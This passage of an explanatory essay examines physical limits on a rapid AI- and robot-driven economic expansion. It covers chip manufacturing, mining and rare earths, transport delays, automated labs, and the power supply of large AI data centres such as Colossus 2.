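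But the margin is thin and disappears if several things go wrong together. With one supervisor for every five robots, payback takes more than two and a half years, and with one for every three, the robot loses money. Under the assumptions in the last row, a $100,000 robot would save 29 cents an hour and wear out long before it paid for itself. Wages matter just as much. Most humanoids work in China, where labour is cheaper, and at $8 an hour for both workers and supervisors, even the $30,000 robot would run at a small loss. A workplace that opens for only one shift also loses most of the benefit of a machine that can run day and night.

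The table leaves out the cost of running the AI that controls the robot. Binder's central estimate is that a server with eight AI chips could run about 30 robots at once. Renting one costs about $20 an hour, or roughly 67 cents an hour per robot. If a robot needed ten times as much computing, the cost would be $6.70 an hour, more than the whole saving in the last row. Robots are therefore cheap to run only if computing is cheap, and AgiBot already names chip supply as one of its main challenges.

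### Why chip plants take years

Engineers make a chip by building layers of tiny circuits on a disc of silicon called a wafer. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Even if each step succeeded 99.99 per cent of the time, about a tenth of the chips would be ruined.

A chip factory's building alone takes a year or more to construct, because it needs nearly dust-free air, extremely pure water and floors that hardly vibrate. Engineers then install the machines and adjust them until enough of the chips work. They can test a single step within days, but some faults show up only in finished wafers, so each round of correction can take months. More robots on the building site would speed up construction much more than they would shorten the wait for finished wafers.

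Few companies build chipmaking machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only one that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Each costs about $200 million or more and uses mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. A few American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, dominate most of the other important steps.

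The Arizona plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a test of how quickly this work can move. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it lacked enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. The plant began volume production in late 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement, and TSMC said the share of working chips was comparable to that in Taiwan. In 2024 about half of the plant's roughly 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan.

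TSMC's Arizona plant shows that chipmaking know-how can move within a few years, at least for a process that already runs well elsewhere. But TSMC relied heavily on people who had done the work before, and it moved only one stage of production. It still had to send the plant's first AI chips to Taiwan for packaging, which joins them to their memory.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee uses chipmaking to argue that AI systems may lack tacit knowledge they need, which is knowledge that workers use but have not written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could well need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

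In her discussion with Lee, Cotra replies that companies will have a financial reason to train AI systems on this work before anyone disappears, so the systems will already have much of the knowledge. She adds that they may also become good enough at learning to recover the rest from textbooks and experiments, doing the work badly at first and then improving.

Lee doubts that the incentive is as strong as it sounds. He says chip plants have already automated most routine work, so replacing the remaining people would save their wages without making the machines run much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more plants. She expects demand for AI chips to exceed what TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people is one thing that slows new plants down. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, and suggests that the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise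 may be the real bottleneck. If he is right, that strengthens Cotra's first reply, because whoever captured the expertise could sell it many times.

Her first reply is the more convincing one. Chip machines already record enormous amounts of data, and an AI system that spent several years watching engineers respond to faults could learn which adjustments worked. The developer could then copy that system to every plant, whereas TSMC had to fly people to Arizona. The main obstacle may be commercial, since TSMC and its suppliers guard this knowledge closely and might not let an AI company train on it.

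The problem with the second reply is that a wafer takes three months to make. A very intelligent system could learn more from each experiment and run many at once, but it could not see the result of a full production run any sooner. It would probably need more than a few months, but less than decades. Lee's example is also harsher than the Arizona case, where the teachers were still available. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for AI systems that suddenly lose their human experts, but a much smaller one for a company that has years to prepare.

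### Would chips stop the doublings?

Some critics of Binder's model think that chips would limit the growth of the whole economy, because nobody could double the output of such a complex industry every year. Binder answers that chips are a small part of the equipment a robot economy needs, even if they cost much more than he assumes. Such an economy could afford to spend far more on them, and it could start new plants early to allow for the time they take to build. He also concedes that he has not studied the industry in detail and that one of his broader categories could contain a hidden bottleneck.

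His central estimate is that one eight-chip server replaces about 130 workers, so replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about 10 million chips. The first Arizona plant was planned for 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yielded 50 good chips, a plant of that size could make about 12 million a year. The chips would also need memory and packaging, but on these figures a shortage of chip plants would hardly delay the first robots.

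However, the estimate of computing per worker could be a hundred times too low. The same workforce would then need a billion chips, or the yearly output of more than 80 such plants, and the robots would compete for chips with every other use of AI. Binder expects any such problem to be brief because AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

Starting plants early is harder than it sounds when everything is growing quickly. If capacity has to double every $D$ years and a plant takes $T$ years to build, the capacity under construction, as a multiple of what already exists, must be

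$$R = 2^{T/D} - 1$$

If chip factories take three years to build and capacity doubles every year, companies would need to have seven times the existing capacity under construction at any moment. If capacity doubles every two years, they would need 1.8 times. Companies can pay for the buildings, but the suppliers of the machines would have to expand first. ASML had sold roughly 300 of its extreme ultraviolet machines by the end of 2025 and was delivering about 50 a year. To double the number in use within a year, it would have to deliver six times as many, and the firms that make its mirrors and lasers would have to increase their output by the same factor.

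The chips' small share of total cost is therefore a weaker defence than Binder suggests. It means the economy could pay for them, but a cheap part can still stop a production line if nobody can make it in time. His better defence is that the first doublings may not need many more chips. Companies could move chip production from phones and laptops to robots, run AI models that need less computing, or use older kinds of chip for simple machines. One critic suggests that chips might become the bottleneck at about the fourth doubling instead of the first, which would give suppliers several years to expand.

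Some companies are already trying to make more chips themselves. Tesla told investors in mid-2026 that it was choosing sites and buying equipment for semiconductor manufacturing. If a well-funded newcomer could open an advanced plant in two or three years, that would be strong evidence against chip production being a bottleneck. If a newcomer without TSMC's experts took as long as TSMC did in Arizona, yearly doubling of chip production would look very unlikely until AI systems had learned chipmaking.

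## Raw materials and transport

Every robot and chip plant contains metal that somebody has to mine, refine and ship. When people say that minerals will limit an automated economy, they may mean that the ground holds too little, that mines and refineries can't expand fast enough, or that whoever controls the supply will refuse to sell. Either of the last two can make a metal very hard to get even when there is plenty of it in the ground.

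### How much is left in the ground

Miners usually take the richest ore first. As it runs out, they have to dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the equipment needed rises in proportion:

$$m = \frac{G_0}{G}$$

Here $G_0$ is the share of metal in today's ore, $G$ is the share in future ore, and $m$ is how many times as much mining equipment each tonne of metal would require as it does today. Copper ore held about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and holds about 0.5 per cent now. Binder expects an economy five times today's size to use ore with 0.25 per cent copper, so $m$ would be 2. Smelting would cost the same as it does now, because mills first concentrate all ore to a standard purity.

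| Metal | Economy 2 times today's size | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, a rare earth | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Binder concludes that copper, nickel, lead and zinc will need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings of the economy, and iron about 1.5 times. Together these changes would lower the growth rate from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year, adding about eight days to each doubling. The effect is small because mining makes up only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new equipment and buildings, and most of the metal in them is steel.

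This estimate covers only the first few doublings. Growing the economy tenfold takes a little over three doublings, and by then copper miners would be close to the mineralogical barrier, an ore grade of about 0.1 per cent. Below that grade, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals rather than concentrated in separate grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder says his formula probably breaks down around that point.

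Before then, industry could replace much of its copper with aluminium. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper, which hardly matters in a factory pump, but a robot's finger has no room for the larger motor.

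One reader of Binder's series objected that gold and silver are much scarcer, and that extracting today's output from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. This is plausible for gold. Common rock holds about 4 grams of gold per thousand tonnes, roughly 250 times less than typical ore. Miners would have to process more than 800 billion tonnes of rock a year to match today's output, and at $140 a tonne that would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year.

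But electronics and other technology use only about 7 per cent of the gold sold each year, and most of the rest becomes jewellery, coins and bars. People have already mined more than 200,000 tonnes, which would last for centuries at the rate industry uses gold today. If that use doubled every year, however, the stock would last only about nine years, so manufacturers would also have to use less gold in each device. The reader expected them to do so as the price rose, and chipmakers have already replaced many of their gold wires with copper. Silver use is harder to reduce because more than half of silver goes to industry, but copper conducts almost as well, and makers of solar panels have begun switching to it.

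### How fast mines can open

Copper, for example, exists in large amounts but is slow to mine. S&P Global's *Copper Discoveries Lag as Industry Focuses on Expansion Over Addition* (2026) lists 263 major deposits found between 1990 and 2025. They contained 1.4 billion tonnes of copper, about 60 years of production at today's rate. But 165 of them have never produced copper, and only 17 of those have reached construction or the final preparations for production.

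Supply is having trouble keeping up even with ordinary growth in demand. According to *Acid test* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects copper demand to rise by a little over a quarter by 2040, and still projects that mines will produce 25 per cent less than the world needs in 2035.

An industrial explosion would require much more. By Binder's figures, people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper in all of history, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling everything that contains copper would take about as much again, or 35 years of mining at the present rate. Doing it in one year would take 35 times the world's present mining capacity. A robot economy would not have to duplicate houses, and it would start small, so its first doublings would need far less. In Binder's model of the transition, metals double within months because factories redirect metal from other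 uses, which they can do only once.

New mines take a long time to open. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) found an average of 16 years from discovery to production for 232 mines of all kinds. The average was 14 years for mines already operating and nearly 30 for those that have not opened, mainly because of permits. Copper mines average 17.5 years.

Manalo's claim that the 30-year figure is five times the lead time of the 1990s overstates the trend. The study covers mines discovered since 1990, so any that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years. The mines still waiting to open are also the slow ones, since the quick ones have already opened.

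Exploration and studies take up almost 12 years of a copper mine's lead time, according to the International Copper Association Australia (2024). AI could shorten much of this work by choosing better places to drill, interpreting the samples and writing the engineering studies, and robots could drill around the clock.

They would have less influence on decisions about who may use the land. The Resolution copper deposit in Arizona lies under a site that Native American tribes consider sacred. The mine was due to open in 2030, 35 years after the deposit was discovered, but its owner now expects it to open in the mid-2030s. In March 2026 a court let the company take over the land and federal officials approved the environmental study, but state permits for water, air and waste are still pending. The copper also lies a kilometre underground, so construction will take longer than usual. A government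 in a hurry could overrule the objections, as wartime governments have done, but that would be a political choice.

Companies can avoid part of the wait by expanding existing mines, but *Acid test* reports that the capital needed for each unit of extra capacity has risen 65 per cent since 2020. For copper, at least, mining is the slow step, since smelters are much easier to add. China has increased its share of the world's copper smelting from about 15 per cent to half since 2005, and there are now so many smelters that the standard yearly fee for processing a tonne of copper concentrate has fallen to zero.

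### Who controls the magnets

For rare earths, the difficult steps are refining and magnet-making. These 17 metals include neodymium, used in the strong permanent magnets in robot motors, and dysprosium and terbium, which help those magnets keep their strength when hot. This heat resistance matters for humanoids because their motors are prone to overheating.

If a humanoid contained 3 kilograms of magnets, a million humanoids would need only 3,000 tonnes, roughly 1 per cent of the world's yearly output. Those magnets would contain 60 to 120 tonnes of dysprosium. Much faster growth would eventually be wasteful, because rare earths occur together in fixed proportions. Binder estimates that for each tonne of dysprosium they wanted, miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material and stockpile or discard the rest. But neither geology nor factory capacity would prevent manufacturers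 from building the first few million robots.

A government could slow robot production by refusing export licences for rare earths. China refined about 85 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2025, down from over 90 per cent in 2023, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). When China began requiring export licences in April 2025, some carmakers outside China had to cut or pause production, and Elon Musk said the rules were delaying Tesla's Optimus robot.

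China has since added and suspended other controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describe the controls on rare earths, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes those on metals used in chips.

| Chinese export control | Status in early December 2026 |
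|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium (April 2025) | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths, and on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling goods with possible military uses to the US military (2024) | In force |

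Other countries are building their own supply chains, but unevenly. The IEA finds that planned refineries outside China could handle only two-thirds of the rare earths that mines there are expected to produce in 2035, and planned magnet factories only one-third. Few companies outside China make the processing equipment, and they take a long time to deliver it. Money is a lesser obstacle, because rare earths account for less than 1 per cent of a car's value, so buyers could pay several times the present price.

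Designers can also avoid these magnets by using ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size, or by using motors that need no permanent magnets. Both options are reasonable for a conveyor belt but unsuitable for a robot's hand.

An automated economy inside China would face none of these restrictions. Control over rare earths therefore has much more effect on which countries could build robots quickly than on whether any country could.

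### Goods in transit

Mines, refineries and factories are often on different continents, and goods cannot be used while they are in transit. If a factory uses 1,000 tonnes of copper a day and each shipment spends 40 days at sea, 40,000 tonnes are always on ships, worth about $560 million at late-2026 prices.

In a slowly growing economy, this costs the owner little more than interest. When equipment can double within a year, waiting is much more expensive. Binder accounts for the delay by multiplying the capital that an industry needs by

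$$e^{g\tau}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate and $\tau$ is the delay in years. With growth of 3 per cent a year, a three-month delay raises the capital needed by less than 1 per cent. With growth of 0.7 a year, it raises it by 19 per cent. The next table gives Binder's growth rates for delays in delivering and installing everything except buildings.

| Average delay | Growth per year | Doubling time |
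|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 11 months |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 13 months |

Transport is only part of these delays, so slow ships would add weeks to each doubling of the economy. Companies could save some of that time by moving factories closer to mines. They already process copper ore beside the mine, because 200 tonnes of ore yield only one tonne of metal.

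An average delay can't represent a closed route, though. *Acid test* describes what happened after the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed in February 2026. About half of the world's seaborne sulphur had passed through the strait, and miners need sulphuric acid to dissolve copper from some ores. More than 15 per cent of the world's newly mined copper depends on this method. China then banned exports of the acid from May until the end of the year, and some producers had only 30 to 60 days of supplies left. Acid makes up about 13 per cent of a typical plant's costs, but the plant can't produce any copper without it.

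### Mines, lorries, ports and warehouses without people

Mines have gone further than most industries in replacing drivers. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 haul trucks on surface mines that drive themselves or are equipped to do so. China has 3,843 of them, almost seven times the 562 it had in 2024, according to Mining Technology. Haul trucks suit automation because they repeat the same routes on private roads.

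In Western Australia's Pilbara region, more than 90 per cent of Rio Tinto's trucks drive themselves, and the Roy Hill mine converted the last of its 78 trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, as Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. Rio Tinto's mostly driverless trains carry the ore to port, and staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, oversee the trucks, trains and drills.

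These mines still employ many people. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes an earlier visit to one of Rio Tinto's sites, which had about 50 driverless trucks and 400 workers on site at any time. One controller in Perth could watch 25 trucks, so about two controllers had replaced 50 drivers per shift. People still operated the excavators, loaders and bulldozers and repaired the machines. Rough roads stopped some of the trucks, and others had lost traction on wet roads.

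Digging is harder to automate than hauling. Cooper (2026) describes a Chinese system in which trucks drive themselves but people operate the excavators remotely, and says that companies have yet to prove they can run a whole mine autonomously at commercial scale. A mining researcher told Evans that underground mines will probably stay only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future. Mining Technology put the autonomous share of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders at 4.2 per cent.

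Driverless trucks on public roads are several years behind. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers. People still load the trailers, inspect the trucks and repair them by the roadside.

At the most automated ports, driverless vehicles carry containers and software-controlled cranes stack them. In 2021 the International Transport Forum counted about 50 terminals with such equipment, roughly 4 per cent of world capacity, and found that they were generally no more productive than ordinary ones. Dockworkers still fasten and release the containers on the ships, which requires reaching and twisting in awkward places. On the US east coast, the dockworkers' contract bars fully automated equipment until 2030.

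Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025 and about 1.5 million employees company-wide. Most of the robots move shelves or packages. Amazon's Vulcan robot, which has a sense of touch, can handle about three-quarters of the items in stock, and people handle the rest.

In all four places, machines have mostly taken over moving things along prepared routes. People do the digging, fastening, picking and repairing, and these tasks are the bottlenecks. For example, a mine that doubled its driverless trucks would still need more fitters.

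### Can AI find better materials by thought alone?

A strong magnet without rare earths would remove one of these problems, and AI systems can already search for new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently. But the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

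Knowing the formula for a promising material may be easier than manufacturing it. Physicists reported in 1972 that a compound of iron and nitrogen was extraordinarily magnetic. It contains no rare earths, and both ingredients are cheap. But the compound is hard to make in bulk and breaks down when it gets hot, so more than fifty years later a company in Minnesota was still building its first full-size factory.

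Robot-run laboratories try to speed up making and testing materials. The best-known is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Software picks a recipe based on published ones, and robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Other software compares the X-ray pattern with the pattern expected for the target compound. If less than half of the sample is the target compound, the system tries another recipe. In 2023 the laboratory's researchers reported that it had tested 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

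Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues checked the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. About two-thirds of its successes were probably known compounds in which two metals share the same positions at random. In the predicted versions, each metal had its own positions. The two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns, and the software did not check for the random one. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but maintained that the laboratory had shown it could make compounds by itself.

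The critics have the better case on novelty, but their objection is mostly about reasoning, and a more capable AI system might have noticed the problem in the same data. The robots did carry out about 21 experiments a day without anyone handling the powders.

Later laboratories have produced more useful results. In 2025 researchers at MIT reported that their CRESt system had tried more than 900 mixtures in three months and found a fuel-cell catalyst that gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. A group at North Carolina State University collected about ten times as much data as before by measuring chemicals continuously during each reaction instead of waiting for it to finish. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robot-run biology laboratory, where it cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. This took six rounds of experiments and more than 36,000 mixtures,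 even though the model could propose new mixtures within minutes.

When each round depends on the results of the last, the total time is

$$T = n(t_d + t_e)$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds, $t_d$ is the time to design each one and $t_e$ is the time to run it. Ten rounds with a week of design and three weeks of experiments take 40 weeks. If an AI system designed each round instantly, they would still take 30. If its designs were also good enough to halve the number of rounds, the total would fall to 15. More robots can test more samples in each round, but they can't make a furnace cycle any shorter.

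Durability tests are the hardest to speed up. Engineers can age a magnet by heating it, or a robot tendon by flexing it faster than normal, but these harsher conditions may cause failures that would never happen in use and miss others that would.

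## Energy and the time it takes to build

Mines, refineries and robot factories all need electricity, and none of them can produce anything until it is built. AI data centres are a good test of how quickly large sites can be built and powered today, because the companies behind them have plenty of money and are in a hurry. The largest need as much power as a city such as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks them by IT power, the electricity that a site's computers can draw. In November, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, ranked first with about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, ranked second with about 946.

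Colossus 2 is the more useful case because its builder, xAI, avoided most of the usual queues. SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026.

### From a warehouse to 946 megawatts

xAI did not start with an empty field. It bought an existing warehouse and two neighbouring plots for $80 million, according to Data Center Map. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which combines satellite images with company documents.

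| Date | Progress | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins beside the warehouse | 0 |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers in place, gas turbines not yet fully connected | 0 |
| October 2025 | First group of chips running | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | Second group running, first large set of dry coolers finished | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Next expansion finished | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building finished | 1,531 MW |

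xAI's site took about fifteen and a half months to go from the first land clearing to 946 megawatts. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a prospectus for investors, says the first group of chips took 91 days and the second took 64, compared with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. The 91 days must leave out some preparation, since the first group started running almost eight months after the land clearing. The comparison also favours xAI because it already had a building. xAI still built quickly, since GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the very large sites Epoch tracks take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation.

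Cooling did not delay the project for long, because xAI could install chillers and fans in batches as the chips arrived. Electricity was harder to get, and as of May 2026, Colossus 2 had no grid supply, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. New sites wait five years or more for a connection in Virginia and in PJM, the grid that covers much of the eastern United States. In Memphis, the local utility was still studying its options a few months after work on the site began.

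In July 2025 xAI bought a former power station in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from the data centre and across the state line. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* links the choice to growing opposition to more gas turbines in Memphis. xAI filled the site with trailer-mounted turbines. Cleanview counted 59, with a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, in satellite images from May 2026. That fits Epoch's estimate for June, since cooling and other equipment typically add 20 to 40 per cent to the power the computers need.

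### Permits and the courts

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit, because they were on trailers and each would stay for less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. According to its complaint, at least 27 turbines were on the site, and together they could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. On 30 October, a federal judge rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case continues.

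So far the law has not slowed Colossus 2 much, because xAI finished most of the site before the court ruled. The possible fines are also small compared with the income. They can reach $124,426 a day for each violation, so if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day, the fines for a full year would be about $1.2 billion. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at Colossus 2 and its smaller predecessor. An order to switch off the turbines would harm xAI far more than the fines. xAI told the court that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them, and SpaceX lists injunctions and revoked permits among its business risks, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

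The xAI case partly supports Binder's argument that if one state refuses automated industry, another will accept it. xAI only had to move its power plant six miles, across a state line. But federal law applies in both states, and people living near the line breathe the same air on either side.

Other companies can't all copy this method, because there are not enough trailer-mounted turbines. xAI's main supplier, Solaris, has committed about 1,140 megawatts to xAI, two-thirds of Solaris's order book. Many other companies want to try it. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run their own power supply off the grid.

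### Queues for turbines and transformers

A company that wants permanent equipment has to wait for a place in somebody's factory. The waiting time is roughly

$$W = \frac{Q}{s}$$

where $Q$ is the capacity that customers have already ordered or reserved and $s$ is how much the factory makes each year. GE Vernova, a large American maker of gas turbines, had 116 gigawatts under contract in July 2026 and was close to making 20 gigawatts a year, which gives a wait of almost six years. It was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, as Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports. More than half of the total, 63 gigawatts, consisted of reserved slots that customers had not yet turned into firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), so the queue could shrink if some of them drop out.

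The other big manufacturers also have large backlogs. Jaffe (2026) puts them at 69 gigawatts for Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy has sold all its production until its 2028 financial year.

Transformers, which raise or lower voltage, have similar queues. A Wood Mackenzie survey in mid-2025 found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid, according to Power Magazine. Wood Mackenzie's own *Mind the gap* gives 143 weeks for step-up transformers. More recent reports give longer waits for the biggest units, up to four years in pv magazine (2026) and three to five years in The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*.

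| What a new site needs | Typical wait | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection in Virginia or PJM | 5 years or more | Studies, approvals, new lines |
| Large gas turbine | 2 to 5 years | Full factories |
| Large transformer | 2.5 to 5 years | Full factories, scarce materials |
| Switchgear, which isolates electrical faults | Until 2029 at some suppliers | Full factories |
| A newly trained electrician | 4 to 5 years | Length of an apprenticeship |
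| Chillers and dry coolers | Months at Colossus 2 | Manufacture and installation |

Most of the wait for a transformer or turbine is time in the queue, which would disappear if manufacturers had enough capacity. Binder estimates that a power transformer spends about three months in production, a tenth of the average wait.

Gas turbine makers are expanding cautiously. GE Vernova plans to make 24 gigawatts of turbines a year by 2028 and 30 by 2030. E&E News' *Data centers drive gas demand — and help a turbine-maker* reports that the company has installed 325 new machines in its existing factories and expects to add 75 more by the end of 2026. Turbine makers are cautious because they expanded for a boom around 2000 and had far too much capacity when it ended. Expansion is also physically limited, because the hottest blades in a large turbine are single crystals of metal that only a few foundries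 can cast. A manufacturer that was sure of demand could pay for new foundries, but it would still have to wait for them to be built.

Skilled workers are scarce for a similar reason. A company can hire electricians away from other projects, but that speeds up one site by delaying another. Only training increases the number of electricians, and it takes about as long as waiting for a turbine. Capable robots would remove this shortage almost at once, because a developer could copy the skill to every new machine.

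This helps to explain how AI data centres can grow so quickly while the power industry does not. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than Binder's whole economy would double. But a single site can draw on the world's spare turbines, chips and electricians, whereas an economy that doubles has to supply its own.

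### How much electricity would robots use?

Robots would need little electricity if Binder's assumptions are right. He assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kilowatt, which is plausible for a humanoid, since a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would then last two hours. At that rate, ten million robots working around the clock would need 10 gigawatts.

Their computing would add to that. Binder's figure for the human brain, a quadrillion operations a second or one petaFLOP/s, comes from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith. Binder assumes servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which perform 30 petaFLOP/s and draw 12 kilowatts. The power needed for $N$ robots is then

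$$P = N\left(1 + \frac{12c}{30}\right)\ \text{kilowatts}$$

where $c$ is the number of petaFLOP/s that each robot needs. Because the figure for the brain is so uncertain, the table includes cases with 10 and 100 times the computing.

| Computing per robot | Robots | Computing | Total for ten million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 petaFLOP/s | 10 GW | 4 GW | 14 GW |
| 10 petaFLOP/s | 10 GW | 40 GW | 50 GW |
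| 100 petaFLOP/s | 10 GW | 400 GW | 410 GW |

China has about 3,900 gigawatts of generating capacity. The United States has about 1,300 and uses about 500 on average. Fourteen gigawatts would therefore be about 3 per cent of average American use, and 410 gigawatts would be most of it, without counting the power needed to cool the servers.

Epoch estimates that the chips in Colossus 2 equal about 1.1 million H100s, so by Binder's central figure they could run about four million robots. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the same chips could run only about 42,000, close to the number of humanoids that manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

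The 400-gigawatt case would probably prove too expensive before it strained the grid. Renting the computing for one robot would cost about $67 an hour at current prices, more than twice the $30 wage that Binder assumes. At that price, companies would wait for cheaper chips before building ten million robots, and those chips would probably also use less power. The newer chips at Colossus 2 already use little more than half as much electricity as Binder's servers for the same computing.

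New power plants could supply the central case fairly quickly. The United States planned to add 86 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2026, nearly all of it solar, wind or batteries, according to Energy Storage Wire's *Eighty Weeks for a Transformer*. Solar panels and wind turbines run well below full power most of the time, and batteries generate nothing, so these additions might raise average output by 15 to 20 gigawatts. Ten million robots and their computers would use about as much power as one year's additions provide.

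Making goods would take far more energy than running the robots that make them. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, and the world's smelters use roughly 120 gigawatts on average, 12 times as much as the bodies of ten million robots would use. If robots allowed industry to double its output, most of the new demand for electricity would come from furnaces, smelters and factory machines.

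### Doubling the electricity supply

This is why electricity determines the speed of the transition in Binder's model, in which supply takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. For the United States, the first doubling would mean adding an average of 125 gigawatts of actual output each year, about seven times the increase planned for 2026. Meeting one year's addition with gas turbines alone would take more than six years of GE Vernova's current production.

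China's electricity generation doubled between 2000 and 2006, starting from about a third of today's American level. A four-year doubling in the United States would be faster and add much more generation, but it is conceivable with the robot labour and round-the-clock factories that Binder assumes. If transformer and turbine manufacturers kept expanding as cautiously as they do now, the first doubling would take longer than four years.

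### When the oil runs short

Fuel is a separate limit. Binder finds that oil is the one natural resource that would truly run short once the economy had grown severalfold. People have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels so far, and companies could recover about 1.5 trillion more. He estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into making the buildings and equipment that now exist. Doubling that stock with today's methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process, so the remaining oil would be enough. Growing it to five times its present size would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, which is more than companies could recover.

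Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. One reader of Binder's series pointed out that plants can turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, as a few already do, so an oil shortage wouldn't ground every aircraft or stop every digger.

Binder estimates that ending the use of fossil fuels would raise total electricity demand by only 42 per cent, because an electric motor does the same work as an engine with about a third of the energy. The larger problem is that solar farms, batteries and nuclear plants need more equipment for each unit of electricity than gas plants do. At today's costs, an all-electric economy would take closer to two years than one to double in size.

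Even that could be optimistic if most of the power came from the sun. Another reader objected that the four hours of battery storage in Binder's series were not nearly enough for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, and added that batteries can be expensive. His fastest growth rates require factories to run all night. An automated economy could use fewer batteries by stopping some machines after dark, but it would then need more machines for the same output. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper over the past decade, and further price drops would reduce the problem.

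### Why delay slows compound growth

Slow construction, like slow shipping, holds back a fast-growing economy by tying up materials that could be in use. The steel in a half-built power station, for example, could have gone into equipment that was already making more equipment.

Suppose that a dollar's worth of working equipment makes $r$ dollars' worth of new equipment a year, after replacing what wears out, and that new equipment starts work after a delay of $\tau$ years. The equipment that starts work today was made $\tau$ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of $e^{-g\tau}$. The growth rate $g$ therefore has to satisfy

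$$g = r e^{-g\tau}$$

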